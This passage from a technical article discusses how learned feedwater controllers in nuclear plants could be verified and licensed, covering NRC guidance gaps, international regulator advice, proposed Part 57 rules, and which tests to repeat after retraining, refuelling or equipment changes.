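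### Gaps in the NRC's guidance

In October 2024 the NRC published a study by the Southwest Research Institute (SwRI), a research contractor, of how well NRC regulations and guidance suit AI. SwRI examined more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet NRC rules. It found possible gaps in 71 of them and sorted the gaps into eight categories, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The NRC describes its regulatory framework as "generally sufficient" for "super intelligence", its website's current term for AI.

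Three of the categories matter most for a learned controller.

The guides recommend which systems to test before and during startup. SwRI expects AI in a safety system to need full testing, including tests of software malfunctions and fail-safe design, and wants thorough cybersecurity tests for AI in any system. Specifying these tests is sensible, because an owner could satisfy a general instruction to test feedwater control by changing the setpoint a few times, without ever testing the handover to the backup.

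**Periodic testing** is the category with the most guides. SwRI is concerned that these guides assume people will do the testing and monitoring. For a learned controller, what to test seems a bigger problem than who does it. A frozen network gives the same command for the same input every time, so a yearly test with the same signals can reveal only faulty electronics or an altered file. The plant changes, however, so staff should also compare recent plant states with the training data, and recent control performance with the simulator's predictions.

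SwRI found the guides on safety software adequate for AI but thought they might need a supplement. It wants designs to detect inputs very different from the training data, recognise abnormal outputs and stop errors from spreading. An input monitor, a check on each command and an output limiter would do much of this.

SwRI found only two areas where the regulations restrict the method of calculation: emergency core cooling and the fracture toughness of metal. In both, the regulations call for physics-based models with particular features. This restriction applies to the analysis, not to the controller. A network trained to copy a physics program could help an engineer search thousands of pipe breaks for the worst one, but the peak cladding temperature in the FSAR would still have to come from the physics program.

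Dennis reports that an NRC working group preferred to address the gaps with new guidance, which could range from a desk guide for staff to a single regulatory guide for all AI. Its least preferred options were revising the existing guides one by one, relying on industry standards, doing nothing and writing new regulations. The NRC will therefore probably apply its present rules to learned controllers, with more guidance on how to do so.

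### Guidance from other countries

Park and Koo (2023), in *Key Considerations for Improving the Reliability of Deep Learning Models*, set out a verification strategy from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute. A team independent of the developers reviews the plan, the acceptance criteria, the design of the model, the way people labelled the data, and the data set itself. The team then runs three kinds of test with its own test cases:

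- performance tests, which measure accuracy and response time across the intended range
- generalisation tests, which show whether the model has fitted its training data too closely
- robustness tests, which use noisy, faulty and abnormal instrument signals.

The independent test cases and the abnormal signals are the strongest parts of this strategy. Its main weakness is that the team judges performance by average accuracy, which can hide rare failures. Park and Koo also do not describe a closed-loop test, so an owner would have to add one for a controller.

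*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written by the British safety consultancy Adelard for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), gives a less optimistic view of testing. It argues that testing has practical limits because AI is opaque and nobody has fully specified what it should do. It recommends studying the hazards of the whole system before those of the AI component. For the feedwater controller, that means studying what three open valves can do to the plant before estimating how often the network will open them.

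ONR, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) and the NRC published joint advice in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They sort uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how independently the AI acts, as Dennis (2025) explains in *Artificial Intelligence Preparedness*. A feedwater controller with a good limiter would rank fairly low on severity and high on independence, since no operator approves each command. The regulators organise their advice around five subjects: existing safety and security engineering, human and organisational factors, the architecture of the AI, its management over its lifetime, and documentation.

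All three documents build on existing practice. Park and Koo adapt ordinary software verification, while Adelard and the regulators start from the engineering of the wider system. The three approaches differ in how much they rely on tests of the model. Park and Koo's strategy is the easiest to turn into a test plan, but Adelard's better protects an owner against a failure that the tests missed.

Later work has not yet filled the gap between principles and a licence application. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes a mock safety case for AI in real-time plant monitoring, written by an international group that the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency organised, but monitoring is closer to a learned sensor than to a controller. The IAEA has a working group on AI in its network for innovation at operating plants. Adelard also lists a 2024 document on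 AI and functional safety from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, but it is not specific to nuclear plants. In 2025, the NRC considered that existing AI standards did not readily address the gaps SwRI found.

### The NRC's 2026 proposals

On 1 May 2026 the NRC published *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles*, a proposed set of rules called Part 57. For a reactor to qualify, its developer would have to show that an accident would give a dose of no more than 1 rem at the site boundary. The reactor could also contain at most 10 tonnes of uranium, thorium and plutonium, according to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*. The large plants discussed so far would not qualify.

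POWER Magazine reports that the proposal would open the way to remote and autonomous operation and could let one licensed operator oversee a fleet of reactors. The NRC asked the public specific questions about remote and autonomous operation, so the final version may differ.

Part 57 would let a developer analyse one extreme accident instead of a wide range of events. If the dose from that accident is acceptable, the public's safety depends much less on the controller. But the developer would then lack the list of analysed events that engineers use to derive tests for a large plant's controller. A microreactor with no operator on site would still need such tests, at least to show that the reactor won't keep shutting down.

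An executive order requires the NRC to issue the final rule by 23 November 2026. The rule was probably still a proposal in October, because ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* describes a different rule, finalised that month, as the first major reactor rule change completed under the order. The October rule lets applicants for commercial licences use data from federal demonstration reactors. A developer who had run a learned controller on one of these reactors could submit the results, but would have to identify every difference in design, site or hazards that could affect safety.

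The NRC has also proposed a broader overhaul of reactor licensing (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). An owner planning a controller change should check whether the final version alters 50.59. Plants licensed under Part 53 already have their own criteria for changes. In CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, these include whether a change reduces defence in depth more than minimally or leads the owner to identify a new design-basis accident.

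### What a change does to earlier evidence

Test results come from one version of the controller in one version of the plant. Changing either can invalidate some of the evidence without affecting the rest.

| Change | Evidence that usually survives | Evidence in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the network | Tests of the limiter and of the plant simulator | Every test or proof that involves the network's commands |
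| New fuel | Proofs about the network alone | Closed-loop tests in which reactor power responds to the feedwater |
| Replaced feedwater pump | Proofs about the network alone | Closed-loop tests, the simulator's pump model and any limit set as a valve position |

#### Retraining

Retraining adjusts all the parameters together, so a controller that learns to handle one event better may handle another worse. The count of passing tests also goes back to zero.

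A proof may survive if it left room for error. In the earlier reactor example, power stays within 5 points of its target as long as the total error in each step is at most 3 points. Suppose the retrained network's command never differs from the old one by more than *η* points, and the plant model is wrong by at most *W*. The proof still holds if

*η* + *W* ≤ 3.

If *W* is 1 point, the new command may differ from the old one by up to 2 points. The engineer has to establish *η* for every state in the region, which requires a verification program.

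#### New fuel

Refuelling changes the core even if the fuel design stays the same. Engineers already check each new core against the assumptions in the safety analysis. They can add to that check the assumptions used in testing the controller, such as how strongly power responds to colder water. If the new core stays inside the tested range, the old results still apply. If its power responds more strongly than the range allows, engineers have to repeat the tests in which feedwater affects reactor power.

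The input monitor may also need review. A new core can change the normal relationship between power, temperature and boron, so the monitor may classify ordinary operation as unfamiliar.

#### A replaced pump

A new pump can undermine even the simple limiter. In the three-valve example, a cap at about 117% of normal flow kept the total extra flow to 50% of one valve's normal flow. Suppose engineers set that cap as a valve position, and the new pump delivers 5% more water at every position. The most that each valve can pass rises to

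1.167 × 1.05 ≈ 122.5%

of its original normal flow. Three valves can then add 67.5% of one valve's flow, which is well above the 50% in the safety analysis. The network and the limiter have not changed, and a test of either by itself would still pass.

### Deciding which tests to repeat

The owner can work out which tests to repeat only if someone recorded what each test depended on. The procedure below starts with those records.

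1. Give a version number to everything that affects the result: the network's parameters, the code that runs it, the training data, the simulator, the limiter, the monitor, the backup controller and the relevant plant equipment.
2. Beside each test or proof, list the versions that it used.
3. When something changes, suspend every result that depended on it.
4. If the plant has changed, update the simulator first and check it against measurements of the new equipment.
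5. Repeat the proofs about the network alone if the network has changed, and the REGRESSION scenarios after any change.
6. Run the old and new versions side by side in closed loop. Wherever the margin to a limit has shrunk, add tests nearby.
7. If the network has changed, test it on withheld events that the developers have never used, and restart any failure count.
8. Repeat hardware and plant tests where the simulator predicts a clear change or where the change affects timing, wiring or moving parts.
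9. Evaluate the change under 50.59, and lower the cap on the controller's corrections until it has built up a new service record.

Suppose the owner has 300 simulated scenarios to repeat after a pump replacement. At ten minutes a run, one computer can repeat them all in 50 hours, so there is little reason to leave any out. If the owner instead repeats 30 at random and the margin never falls by more than 2 points, the owner can say with 95% confidence only that at most 9.5% of all scenarios lose more than that, which could be 28 of the 300. Selecting which tests to repeat is worthwhile mainly for tests on real hardware or at the plant, where each run takes far more effort.

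The owner must keep the record of a plant change, including the reasons for not seeking an amendment, until the licence ends. It makes sense to keep the network and its test results for as long. The small network described earlier is easy to store, since its 4,673 parameters take up about 19 kilobytes. Keeping a simulator that will still run in 40 years is harder. A checksum, a short number computed from a file, lets staff confirm that the network in the plant is the version that passed the tests.

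Going back to an older version of a controller isn't automatically safe. If a retrained controller performs badly, operators may want to restore its predecessor, but engineers may have tested that version only with a pump that has since been replaced.

### Should the controller learn in service?

A frozen network keeps the same parameters until engineers replace it, while a continuously learning network adjusts its parameters from plant data as it runs. This could help it adapt to slow changes, such as the build-up of deposits in a steam generator.

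Adelard says the owner of a continuously learning system would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, which it considers infeasible in most cases. The 50.59 process would also be awkward to apply, because if each daily update counted as a change to the plant, the owner would need 365 evaluations a year for one controller, compared with about five a year now for a whole reactor unit.

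A network that keeps learning from plant records may gradually lose the responses to accidents that it learned in the simulator, because those records contain so few disturbances. It would also learn the errors of any drifting instrument.

Small updates can also add up. Suppose a program accepts each day's network if its commands differ from the previous day's by at most 0.1 points. Twenty such updates could use up the 2-point allowance in the reactor example, even though each one passed. The program should instead compare each update with the last version that engineers fully tested.

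The predetermined change control plan, which medical regulators use and Dennis's slides cite as a parallel, is a possible compromise. The manufacturer describes in advance which changes it will make to a learned device and how it will test them, and the regulator reviews the plan. A plant owner could ask the NRC to approve a similar plan. Engineers could then retrain the network on new data but not change its inputs, outputs or limiter, and they would have to repeat an agreed set of tests after each retraining.

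Canadian, British and US regulators, quoted by MeriTalk, say the pace of AI development is "somewhat antithetical to the slow and methodical change process" of the nuclear industry. For a feedwater controller, that process is probably fast enough. Deposits build up over months, so engineers can collect data during an 18-month fuel cycle, retrain and test a copy outside the plant, and install it during the refuelling outage. They can then check the new version at low power first during startup.
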